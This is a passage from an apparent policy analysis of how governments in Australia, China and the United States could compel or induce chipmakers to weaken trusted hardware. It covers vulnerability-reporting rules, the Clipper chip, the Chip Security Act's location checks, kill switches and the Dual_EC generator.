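The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology". It excludes a weakness selectively introduced into technology connected with a particular person, which can include a software update on that person's computer. Building weak key generation into a chip's circuits would clearly break the rule against systemic weaknesses, and handing over a firmware signing key almost certainly would too.

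A malicious patch for one rented server is harder to classify. If only one developer uses the server, the patch seems to fall within the exception for a particular person. But the Act also bans a selective weakness that creates a "material risk" of unauthorised access to anybody else's information. An ordinary microcode patch would create that risk, because a thief could use a stolen copy against other servers. Locking the patch to one chip would remove most of that risk. If several customers share the processor, the patch may also endanger the other customers' data.

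The ban also covers actions that make "systemic methods of authentication" less effective, and the chipmaker could argue that attestation is such a method. The government would answer that attestation still works as before on every other chip. This is technically correct, but customers who learned of the patch would trust all attestations less.

The ban also covers building "a new decryption capability", and firmware that exposes encrypted memory looks like one. The government would reply that this clause only illustrates what a systemic weakness is, so the exception for a single target still applies. The wording supports either reading, and there is no known court ruling. A patch locked to one chip that one customer uses would probably be allowed, but a patch that runs on any chip of the same model would probably be banned.

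### How often agencies use the powers, and whether they should have them

Britain does not publish its notices, but Australia publishes yearly totals, which consist almost entirely of voluntary requests. iTnews' *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year* reported 11 uses in 2019–20, the first full year. InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases* reported 30 in 2021–22 and 66 in 2022–23, and all 66 were voluntary. According to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*, the federal police issued their first two compulsory assistance notices in 2023–24, and only the New South Wales police had used compulsion before then.

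The latest official figures are in the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026). Police and anti-corruption agencies made 58 voluntary requests that year, compared with 60 the year before. The report records no assistance or capability notices. Its count of requests excludes any made by ASIO or the other intelligence agencies, which are the most likely to want a foreign developer's weights.

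Law-enforcement agencies defend such powers by pointing to investigations that encryption obstructs, especially into child sexual abuse. Two senior GCHQ specialists made a more technical argument in a 2018 essay, summarised by The Record. They argued that if companies do not provide lawful access, agencies have to hack their targets' devices, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about flaws they ought to report. The same could happen with chips, since an agency that can obtain a signed patch has less need to keep secret a flaw like the one Google found in AMD's signature check, which criminals might also discover. Supporters can add that both countries require a separate warrant wherever one would normally be needed, and that both usually contribute to the company's costs.

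Privacy International disputes that the British system is necessary or lawful, and objects to its secrecy. It also argues that orders like the one Apple reportedly received make everybody's stored data less secure. For trusted chips, this objection is stronger than the GCHQ argument, because a flaw can be repaired, but customers cannot fix a vendor's willingness to sign false firmware.

Australian inspections also suggest that safeguards can be weaker in practice than on paper. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance 2024-2025* found that officers in Western Australia could not adequately show that they had considered whether their voluntary requests were reasonable and proportionate.

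The Australian figures include no capability notices, which may mean that the government is cautious with its strongest power or, equally, that it rarely needs to use it. A company that receives a voluntary request knows that a compulsory notice could follow, and the Act protects it from civil liability if it agrees. Such a request might be enough for a chipmaker that would rather avoid a dispute.

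## Chinese intelligence, cryptography and vulnerability-reporting laws

Chinese law distinguishes requests from orders less clearly than Australian law does. Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies *yaoqiu* help from organisations and citizens, a verb that can mean either "ask" or "require". China, unlike the United States, also requires technology companies to tell the government about security flaws in their products within two days. A vendor can therefore give the state an unrepaired flaw in a trusted chip without betraying anyone, and that flaw can be as useful to the state as a false signature.

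### What the statutes require

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) imposes the broadest duty. Every organisation and citizen must "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep secret what they learn about it. This includes work by state security, police and military intelligence agencies. With the required documents, officers may enter restricted premises, question people and inspect or take files (Article 16). They may also requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment (Article 17). Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

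Article 8 of the law requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse to the "relevant authorities", who must investigate and reply. The Chinese word that some translations render as "sue" means lodging an accusation with an authority. The law does not require a judge or other outsider to approve a demand, and it has no equivalent of Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses, so malicious firmware could count as "necessary" support and a signing key could count as a file.

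The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), whose amended text took effect in January 2026, is narrower. Article 30 obliges "network operators" to give the police and state security organs technical support in protecting national security and investigating crime. The term covers companies that own or manage a network or provide services over one. This plainly includes cloud operators, but a company that only sells chips could argue that it does not operate its customers' networks. Article 24 forbids suppliers of network products to install malicious programs, so a chipmaker could object that malicious firmware is illegal. The Anti-Terrorism Law of 2015 goes further on encryption than either statute, explicitly requiring telecoms and internet companies to help with decryption in terrorism cases.

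The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is aimed at foreign spies, and its Article 7 obliges all enterprises to "guard against and stop espionage", according to the English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Article 32 forbids people and organisations to refuse investigators collecting evidence of espionage. According to NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence centre, the revision extended the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents, data or materials related to national security, without defining that phrase. Investigators who suspected a foreign agent of using a protected server in China could cite this law in a demand to the chipmaker.

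The Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, looks more protective. It reserves two classes of cryptography for state secrets and treats the rest, including the encryption and signatures in an ordinary server chip, as commercial. Article 31 bars cryptography regulators and "relevant departments" from demanding source code or other proprietary information about cryptography from companies in the commercial market, and requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. Article 21 bars officials from forcing companies to transfer commercial cryptography technology. The State Council's revised regulations on commercial cryptography, in force since July 2023, contain similar protections.

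A firmware signing key is plausibly proprietary information of this kind. But Article 31 deals with officials who supervise the market, and "relevant departments" most naturally means other regulators. An intelligence agency could rely on its own statute instead, and there is no known ruling on which law would prevail.

### Whether a Chinese company can refuse

Many Western officials read Article 7 as allowing the Chinese government to compel any Chinese vendor to cooperate. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw signs that the drafters wanted to shift such duties from defence against foreign spies to offence.

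Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, disputed this reading. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun and, as the Financial Times reported, submitted it to the US telecoms regulator. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese statute authorises the government to make an equipment manufacturer plant a backdoor. The firm interpreted "in accordance with the law" to mean that an agency needs a more specific power, and said that the specific duties of technical support fall on network operators.

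Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* challenges the opinion's independence. Zhong Lun's founding partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei had also presented a review by the British firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, but the review carried a disclaimer saying it was not one. These facts justify caution about Zhong Lun's argument but do not refute it, and scholars with no such ties disagree about it. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, wrote more than ten pages rejecting Zhong Lun's analysis. He acknowledges, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*, that his colleague Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supports Huawei's position.

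Zhong Lun's argument is a respectable reading of the text. An American judge might well hesitate to find a power to sabotage products in a general duty to cooperate. But a company can rely on a narrow reading only if somebody independent will enforce it. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to resist judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Chinese law also bars administrative lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and an intelligence demand might well count as one.

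The Communist Party's influence inside companies may matter more than any of these statutes. Jerome Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law at New York University, told CNBC in 2019 that Huawei could not resist an order from the government or the Party, more because of political reality than because of legislation. In 2012, five years before the National Intelligence Law, a US congressional committee concluded that Huawei would have to cooperate with such requests. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic, although the country's agencies had been doing that work for decades.

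Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in 2019 that Chinese organisations must assist intelligence work but that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad. That request gives little protection to a foreign customer of a Chinese chipmaker, because the chipmaker would sign the firmware in China, where Chinese law applies.

No publicly known order under Article 7 has made a company alter a product. That is weak evidence of restraint, because Article 29 punishes anyone who leaks secrets of intelligence work. The Chinese government can probably compel the country's vendors in practice, as much because of politics as because of the wording of Article 7.

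### The two-day rule

Three Chinese government bodies issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products in July 2021, and they took effect that September. They apply to hardware as well as software. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out the duties of each type of company. A chipmaker that learns of a flaw in its product must do the following:

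1. Verify the flaw immediately and assess how much harm it could do.
2. Report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report must cover the product's model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics and likely effects.
3. Tell the supplier if the flaw lies in a bought-in component.
4. Repair the flaw in good time, and tell customers how to protect themselves if they have to act, for example by installing new firmware.

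The two-day deadline applies whether or not a fix exists. In 2021, a company that refused to correct a violation, or whose violation caused serious harm, faced a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $77,000 at the time. According to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI*, the amended Cybersecurity Law has since raised the maximum fine for its most serious violations to 10 million yuan.

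Other guides describe the duty differently. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) places it on network operators, while *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, states that it covers all discovered vulnerabilities. Duan and Xie's version follows the text more closely. Product suppliers must report, while unconnected researchers are only "encouraged" to. Those who don't report to the ministry first can still face consequences. In late 2021 engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software, and told its American maintainers first. The ministry responded by suspending a partnership with the company for six months.

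Researchers may not publish a flaw before the supplier repairs it, unless they first assess the risk with the supplier and report to the authorities. They also may not release tools for exploiting it or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in an AMD processor could therefore tell AMD, but could not warn an American cloud operator before the flaw was public.

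### From the ministry's platform to state security

The Provisions do not mention the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, but *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, traced how vulnerability reports might reach it. The industry ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT runs a database whose charter gives partner organisations access to its data. The partners include the Beijing office of state security's 13th Bureau, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches "attack and defense". A chipmaker's report could therefore reach the Ministry of State Security even if the chipmaker never dealt with it.

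State security also runs a vulnerability database, known as CNNVD, which relies on companies that join voluntarily. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements for all 151 member companies and got 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They based these totals on the membership rules, not on what the companies actually submitted.

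The evidence that state security uses such reports for hacking is older and indirect. In 2017 Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* found signs that the CNNVD database delayed publishing serious flaws while the ministry assessed their value for operations. Cary and Del Rosso note that CNNVD later removed its historical data. They also cite Microsoft, which said in 2022 that the new rules were the likely cause of a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days (flaws with no fix yet).

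Their best new evidence concerns industrial control systems. CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing reports to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared as the manufacturers released fixes. One foreign company told the researchers that it was submitting its own flaws but receiving none in return, and that reports from China had dropped sharply.

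The study does not trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack. The ministry's platform admits only Chinese nationals with Chinese telephone numbers, so Cary and Del Rosso relied on its public help pages and could not establish who may read the reports. They argue that organisations with hacking missions would be negligent not to use their access. The inference is reasonable, but Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law formally allows departments to use information gathered for network protection only for that purpose.

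#### Evidence since 2023

Later work supports the view that the government is keeping more flaws to itself, but complicates the explanation. Intrinsec's *China* (2024) also found a drop in submissions to CNCERT's database and interpreted it as a sign of strategic exploitation. Edwards's *Red Vulns Rising* compared both databases with CVE, the international list of known flaws. After the 2021 rules, CNCERT slowed its publication of flaws missing from that list. But state security's database had slowed nearly a year before the rules, and has recently sped up again. Edwards suggests that officials may be withholding flaws, but also that the way the databases match entries to CVE may have changed.

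Recorded Future counted twelve Chinese uses of zero-days in 2023, five in 2024, and ten out of 104 worldwide in 2025 up to the time of writing. The company suspects that China is stockpiling flaws for a crisis, but concedes that outsiders may simply be detecting fewer attacks. A falling count could result from a growing stockpile, better concealment or less hacking with zero-days, so the count alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

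In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software soon after Microsoft had described them in confidence to security companies, some of them Chinese. teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* dates the notices to 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July. Investigators have not publicly established a leak, and Beijing denied involvement. Microsoft still reduced the early details it gives to companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

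### Why a flaw can replace a backdoor

If AMD had reported the flaw in its microcode signature check in China within two days of hearing from Google, officials there would have known about it roughly four months before the public did. It is not publicly known whether AMD did so. Such a report could have been useful even without a working attack, because a capable team that knew about AMD's published example key would have had most of what it needed to forge patches.

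Attestation would have helped little during those months, because refusing old firmware protects customers only once a fixed version exists. Until then, the newest version still has the flaw, and even a careful customer would accept it.

A state that uses a reported flaw does not need a disloyal engineer or an order that a court or newspaper might discover. If somebody detects the attack, the evidence points to an honest mistake by the vendor. The method also works against foreign vendors that would refuse to build a backdoor. In terms of the four premises, the state no longer has to get the vendor to defeat its own check, because it only has to learn that the check is broken before customers find out.

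However, a reported flaw is less dependable than a signing key. The state cannot choose where the flaw is or what it allows, and it may still need control of the server. Somebody else may also find and publish the flaw, which is more likely now that AI systems search for flaws at scale. The flaw stops being useful once it is patched, though firmware patches spread slowly.

Hoarding flaws also leaves Chinese computers exposed, because they run many of the same chips and programs as computers abroad. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) reports how quickly operators fixed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used in much of the web. A week after the flaw became public, American operators had fixed more than a quarter of the potentially vulnerable services, and Chinese operators only 4%. Because Chinese networks are repaired so slowly, the government takes a considerable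 risk when it delays a warning.

### Chinese and foreign chipmakers

Hygon, a Chinese company whose server processors are based on a design licensed from AMD, sells chips with its own version of protected virtual machines. Under the National Intelligence Law, an agency could ask Hygon for signed firmware or a key, and it could learn of unrepaired flaws in the chips through the two-day rule. Hygon could answer that Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law bans malicious programs and that Article 31 of the Cryptography Law protects its secrets, but it would have to make these arguments to officials of the same government, probably in private. A developer that uploads its model's weights to such a server should not expect attestation to protect the weights from the Chinese government.

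But the government would often have an easier route than going through the chipmaker. A cloud operator in China must give technical support under Article 30, and officials could order a Chinese developer to hand over its weights. The chipmaker is useful mainly when the developer is foreign or when the agency does not want the developer to know.

A foreign chipmaker can keep its signing keys and certificate keys outside China, but the two-day reporting rule is harder to avoid. The Provisions cover suppliers in Chinese territory, which Cary and Del Rosso take to include any company doing business there, and they found that several foreign manufacturers were reporting flaws. A chipmaker might not tell its Chinese subsidiary about a flaw until the fix was ready, and argue that the supplier in China had not yet learned of it, but the Provisions do not clearly allow this. Foreign chipmakers also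 have a commercial reason to report. NVIDIA, which Chinese regulators summoned in 2025 over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, would find it awkward to explain why it had withheld a real flaw.

Staff in China are a separate risk. NCSC warns that the laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist intelligence work. An engineer in Shanghai with access to the company's list of unrepaired flaws could hand it over without needing a signing key, and the duty of secrecy would forbid them to tell their employer. From the company's perspective, this compelled assistance would be infiltration, because nobody in management would have received an order or had a chance to refuse.

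Employees also have reason to fear appearing too loyal to a foreign employer. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security publicised several cases of insiders who had leaked industrial secrets. Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026) reports that one involved a foreign metals company and its Chinese employee, and others concerned semiconductor technology. A chipmaker can reduce the risk by restricting who sees source code and unfixed flaws, though this makes work harder for engineers in China who need both.

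### How American law differs

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must help | Companies and people within the terms of a particular statute or court order | Every organisation and citizen |
| Approval beforehand | A court approves each order, or under Section 702 a yearly programme | The intelligence law requires none from outside the agencies |
| Challenge | The company can go to court, sometimes only in secret | The company can complain to the authorities |
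| Secrecy | Orders are often secret, but the government publishes some totals and rulings | The duty of secrecy is general, and there are no known public totals |
| Unrepaired flaws | Companies may report them voluntarily | Suppliers must report them within two days |

"Assistance" in American surveillance law is nearly as vague as "support" in Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. But American companies have sometimes defeated government demands, as Apple did in Brooklyn and an unnamed company did in the secret surveillance court in 2022. No company is known to have defeated a Chinese intelligence agency's demand. Part of this contrast arises because American orders become public through lawsuits, leaks and newspapers that have few counterparts in China.

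The American government learns of security flaws through its own discoveries, purchases and voluntary reports. It decides whether to tell the vendor through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Recorded Future describes as generally favouring disclosure. But American agencies also exploit flaws that they could help to repair. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft in 2017, by which time somebody had stolen the attack code. Criminals and foreign states later used the code to cause billions of dollars of damage.

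But they cannot order every supplier to report its flaws. In an interview with The World (2024), Cary compared the Chinese system to an America where companies had to report their flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the CIA and NSA then became partners in its database. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which are the most valuable to an intelligence agency.

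## Government functions openly required in chips

A state can also openly demand access to chips or control over them by announcing a standard or passing a law. The state gives up secrecy, but the requirement can apply to every chip of a certain kind, and the vendor has a legal justification for complying.

A function that a published law requires is not a backdoor in the strict sense, because a backdoor is undisclosed. But disclosure protects customers only if they can refuse the function or check that it does no more than the law describes. American buyers could refuse the Clipper chip in the 1990s, and nearly all of them did. Foreign buyers of American AI chips may soon have less choice about accepting location checks.

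### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. It used a classified cipher, Skipjack, with a new 80-bit session key for each call. Manufacturers did not have to use Clipper, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it the standard.

Each chip also had a permanent secret, its unit key, which the government kept in two pieces:

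unit key = A ⊕ B

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit, so that either piece alone looks like a random number and reveals nothing. The two escrow agents were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which held one piece, and an office of the Treasury, which held the other. Investigators with a wiretap order needed both pieces.

At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit law-enforcement access field:

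field = Encrypt(F, Encrypt(unit key, session key) ‖ serial number ‖ checksum)

F was a key that all the chips shared. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits, the serial number 32 and the checksum 16. Investigators would use F to decrypt the outer layer and read the serial number, then get that chip's unit key from the escrow agents. They would use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

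To stop users from simply leaving out the field, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything that arrived without a valid one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short to enforce this. Sixteen bits have only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random fields on their own device until it accepted one, which would take 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze's test device, an encryption card that used the same scheme, needed about 38 milliseconds per attempt:

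65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The user could then send the false field with a message, and the receiving chip would accept it, but investigators would recover only nonsense. The average wait of 42 minutes is too long before a phone call but bearable for an email. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average wait to about five years on the same card, but the 128-bit field had no room for one.

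This flaw let users block the government's access while still using its cipher. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington think tank that opposes encryption backdoors, describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is nearly the opposite. The danger to users came from the stored unit keys, which somebody might steal or misuse. Intel's copies of its chips' provisioning secrets carry a similar risk.

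According to the center, only one commercial phone ever included Clipper, and the government was its main buyer. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held, and outside experts could not properly examine its classified cipher. Free software such as PGP already offered strong encryption without escrow. Because the government had announced the function and left it voluntary, customers could buy something else. A state that wants such a function in widely used products therefore has to make it compulsory or keep it secret.

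### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act deals with the location of chips rather than the data inside them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through third countries. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

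*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether it has been diverted. The bill as introduced allowed only 180 days. Companies must also tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.

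The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a similar text for the annual defence bill in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out three options:

1. Inspectors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
2. An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. The bill calls this an "attestation", but the statement comes from a company and not from a chip.
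3. The chip answers signals, or pings, from a trusted "landmark" server whose location is known.

The department may also accept other methods. The June text excludes chips inside the United States and ordinary server processors such as Intel's and AMD's. In the rented-server example, it would apply only to the GPU, and only if the server were abroad.

Pings work because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond:

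maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up. The chip has to sign the reply with its own key, because otherwise a computer near the landmark could answer for it. Somebody who extracted the key, as *TEE.fail* did with an Intel chip, could still put a copy near the landmark.

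#### The clause on kill switches

A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely. The June text provides that nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A similar provision covers mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, quotes the same words about kill switches and concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. This is too strong, because the clause limits only what the Act directs the department to do, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The kill switch clause also does not stop a vendor from building one voluntarily.

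Within two years of enactment, the department must also study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and it may later require them. A court would probably apply the kill-switch clause to these mechanisms too, since the clause covers the whole text. But because the clause uses the word "direct", one could argue that the department may still choose to require a kill switch, even though the Act does not tell it to.

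#### Status in December 2026

The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the group includes the Chip Security Act and that Scott was the last legislator whose approval was needed. Negotiators were expected to release the bill within days, and its wording may differ from the March and June texts.

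### The arguments over location checks

Supporters such as the CAIS Action Fund point to an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but Faisal reports that Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

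They also argue that pings reveal little, since they place a chip only within about 50 miles and do not expose what it is computing. Location verification could also let exporters sell more freely to countries where the government now fears diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips.

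The industry has questioned whether the tracking technology is ready, and in July 2025 trade associations asked Congress for a feasibility review. But according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, NVIDIA had privately told Bill Foster, who co-wrote the bill, that the tracking was technically feasible.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to the 2025 bill mainly on security grounds. Vendors sell the same chips to American companies, hospitals and military users, so a flaw in the tracking function could expose the location of sensitive systems or give attackers a way to disrupt them. The bill also directed the government to study ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, which the center took as a step towards a kill switch. The June text drops that phrase and doesn't require hardware changes for location checks, which addresses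 part of the objection. The risk to American users would remain if vendors put the same firmware in every chip.

It is harder to answer the center's argument that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Pings can reveal that a chip has moved, but a chip in Singapore may be where its export licence allows and still be training a model for a Chinese shell company.

Rehman supports the Act's aim but thinks it is too weak. It requires "periodic" visits but not surprise ones, and an operator who knows when inspectors will arrive can hide the evidence. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

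### China's accusation about the H20

The bill had an effect in 2025, before any committee had approved it. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company sold in China under American export rules. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice, which alleged "serious security issues" and told NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material.

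The regulator gave two reasons. American legislators had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had reportedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Neither shows that the H20 contained such a function. NVIDIA could have developed the technology without putting it in the H20, and a bill before Congress is not evidence about chips already on sale. The notice did not describe a test, suspicious firmware or unexplained network traffic.

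NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* expands on this reply, citing Clipper as a warning and comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company accepts optional software that the customer controls, but considers a control built into the hardware a permanent flaw.

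The regulator did not substantiate its accusation, but outsiders cannot fully verify NVIDIA's denial because much of the GPU's firmware is closed. The denial also concerns what NVIDIA has put in its chips, not what it could add with a signed update that an operator installs.

The summons was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs saw a greater threat in a formal security review like the one the American memory maker Micron failed in May 2023, after which some Chinese infrastructure operators had to remove its products. A vendor can therefore lose customers over an openly proposed function before the function exists, so it has reason to oppose even a harmless one.

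### From an optional tool to a condition of business

In December 2025, NVIDIA described its new software for managing large groups of GPUs as "opt-in". The software became Fleet Intelligence, which monitors GPUs' health and validates their integrity. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was available for free.

The software estimates location from communication delays and data the server reports about itself, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It probably relies on attestation to establish identity, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that the location feature would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions. If so, the same keys that protect a customer's model weights also help enforce export controls.

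On 30 November 2026, as Huang prepared to testify in Congress, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use the tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that NVIDIA will send inspectors to sites. It calls the tracking "hardware-level", while other reports describe software.

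No statute yet requires this. NVIDIA is imposing on its customers a condition that the government wants. This looks more like inducement than compelled assistance, though the customers have little choice. The tool's reach is still limited. EconoTimes reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, possibly fewer than smugglers took to China in 2024 alone.

### Location, shutdown and access to data

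The public debate often treats tracking, kill switches and backdoors as one thing, but they require different changes to a chip.

| Function | Does it need new vendor-signed firmware? | What would the operator or customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Not for inspections or company assurances; not necessarily for pings | Software on the server and regular outgoing messages |
| Disabling the chip remotely | Yes, if the operator must be unable to remove the function and the chip lacks it already | The chip stops or slows down |
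| Reading data in the protected area | Yes, unless the state has a flaw to exploit or can use a key or false certificate | Possibly nothing |

Transformer reports that pings would need a firmware update, which might cost less than a million dollars to introduce. The CAIS Action Fund expects a software update to be enough. Fleet Intelligence suggests that ordinary software can provide at least a rough location, though new firmware might make the timing more precise.

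An operator can delete or block ordinary software, so a dependable kill switch has to be in the chip's firmware or circuits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a 2024 RAND proposal for chips that perform a limited amount of computation under each licence and then need a new one. The chip would stop unless somebody renewed the licence, so the switch would work without a network connection. NVIDIA can already take the milder step of revoking a chip's certificate, which leaves the chip working for customers who do not ask for attestation.

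Fleet Intelligence cannot by itself read a model's weights inside the area protected by confidential computing. On a server without that protection, any program with administrator rights might be able to copy the weights, so the operator has to trust whoever writes the monitoring software's updates.

#### Reusing a channel

A location channel could help a state that also had malicious firmware. Firmware that handled the 256-bit key protecting traffic between the processor and the GPU could hide the key's 32 bytes in the routine measurements the monitoring software sends out. Someone who had recorded that traffic while the server loaded the weights onto the GPU could then decrypt them. The operator would see the same program contacting the same NVIDIA servers as usual. There is no evidence that anybody has done this, and the firmware would still need NVIDIA's signature.

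Two provisions in the June text would make targeting easier. The Commerce Department could require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party". If vendors met such a requirement with different firmware for different customers, an unusual firmware image on one customer's machine would no longer look suspicious. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, information that chipmakers often lack. However, the listed end-user might be the cloud operator rather than the developer renting the server.

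Within a year, and without any change to the chips, Fleet Intelligence went from an optional tool for operators to monitor their own equipment to a condition of business and a source for government audits. Using it for shutdown or data theft would be a much bigger step, because that would require new code on the server or in the chip. Operators could guard against this by logging what the software sends and by refusing firmware that other customers have not also received. The second precaution would fail if the government required different firmware for different customers.

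## The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator

A state can also weaken a product without a law or an order, by getting vendors to adopt a flawed design that they believe is sound. The best-documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC), a random number generator that came from the NSA and became an American standard in 2006. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict all its output.

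### Why a predictable generator exposes every key

A computer collects a little physical randomness, and a generator uses it to calculate as many numbers as the software needs. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state at one moment can repeat the calculation and get the later numbers.

The same generator often supplies both public and secret numbers. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website's server sends it a random number that anyone on the network can read. The server then uses more numbers from the same generator to make the secret keys. If the public number reveals the generator's state, an eavesdropper can compute those keys. A longer key or a stronger cipher doesn't help, because the eavesdropper can make the same key as the server. The rented server's fresh key pair would be just as exposed, even though its attestation was genuine.

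### Two points and a hidden number

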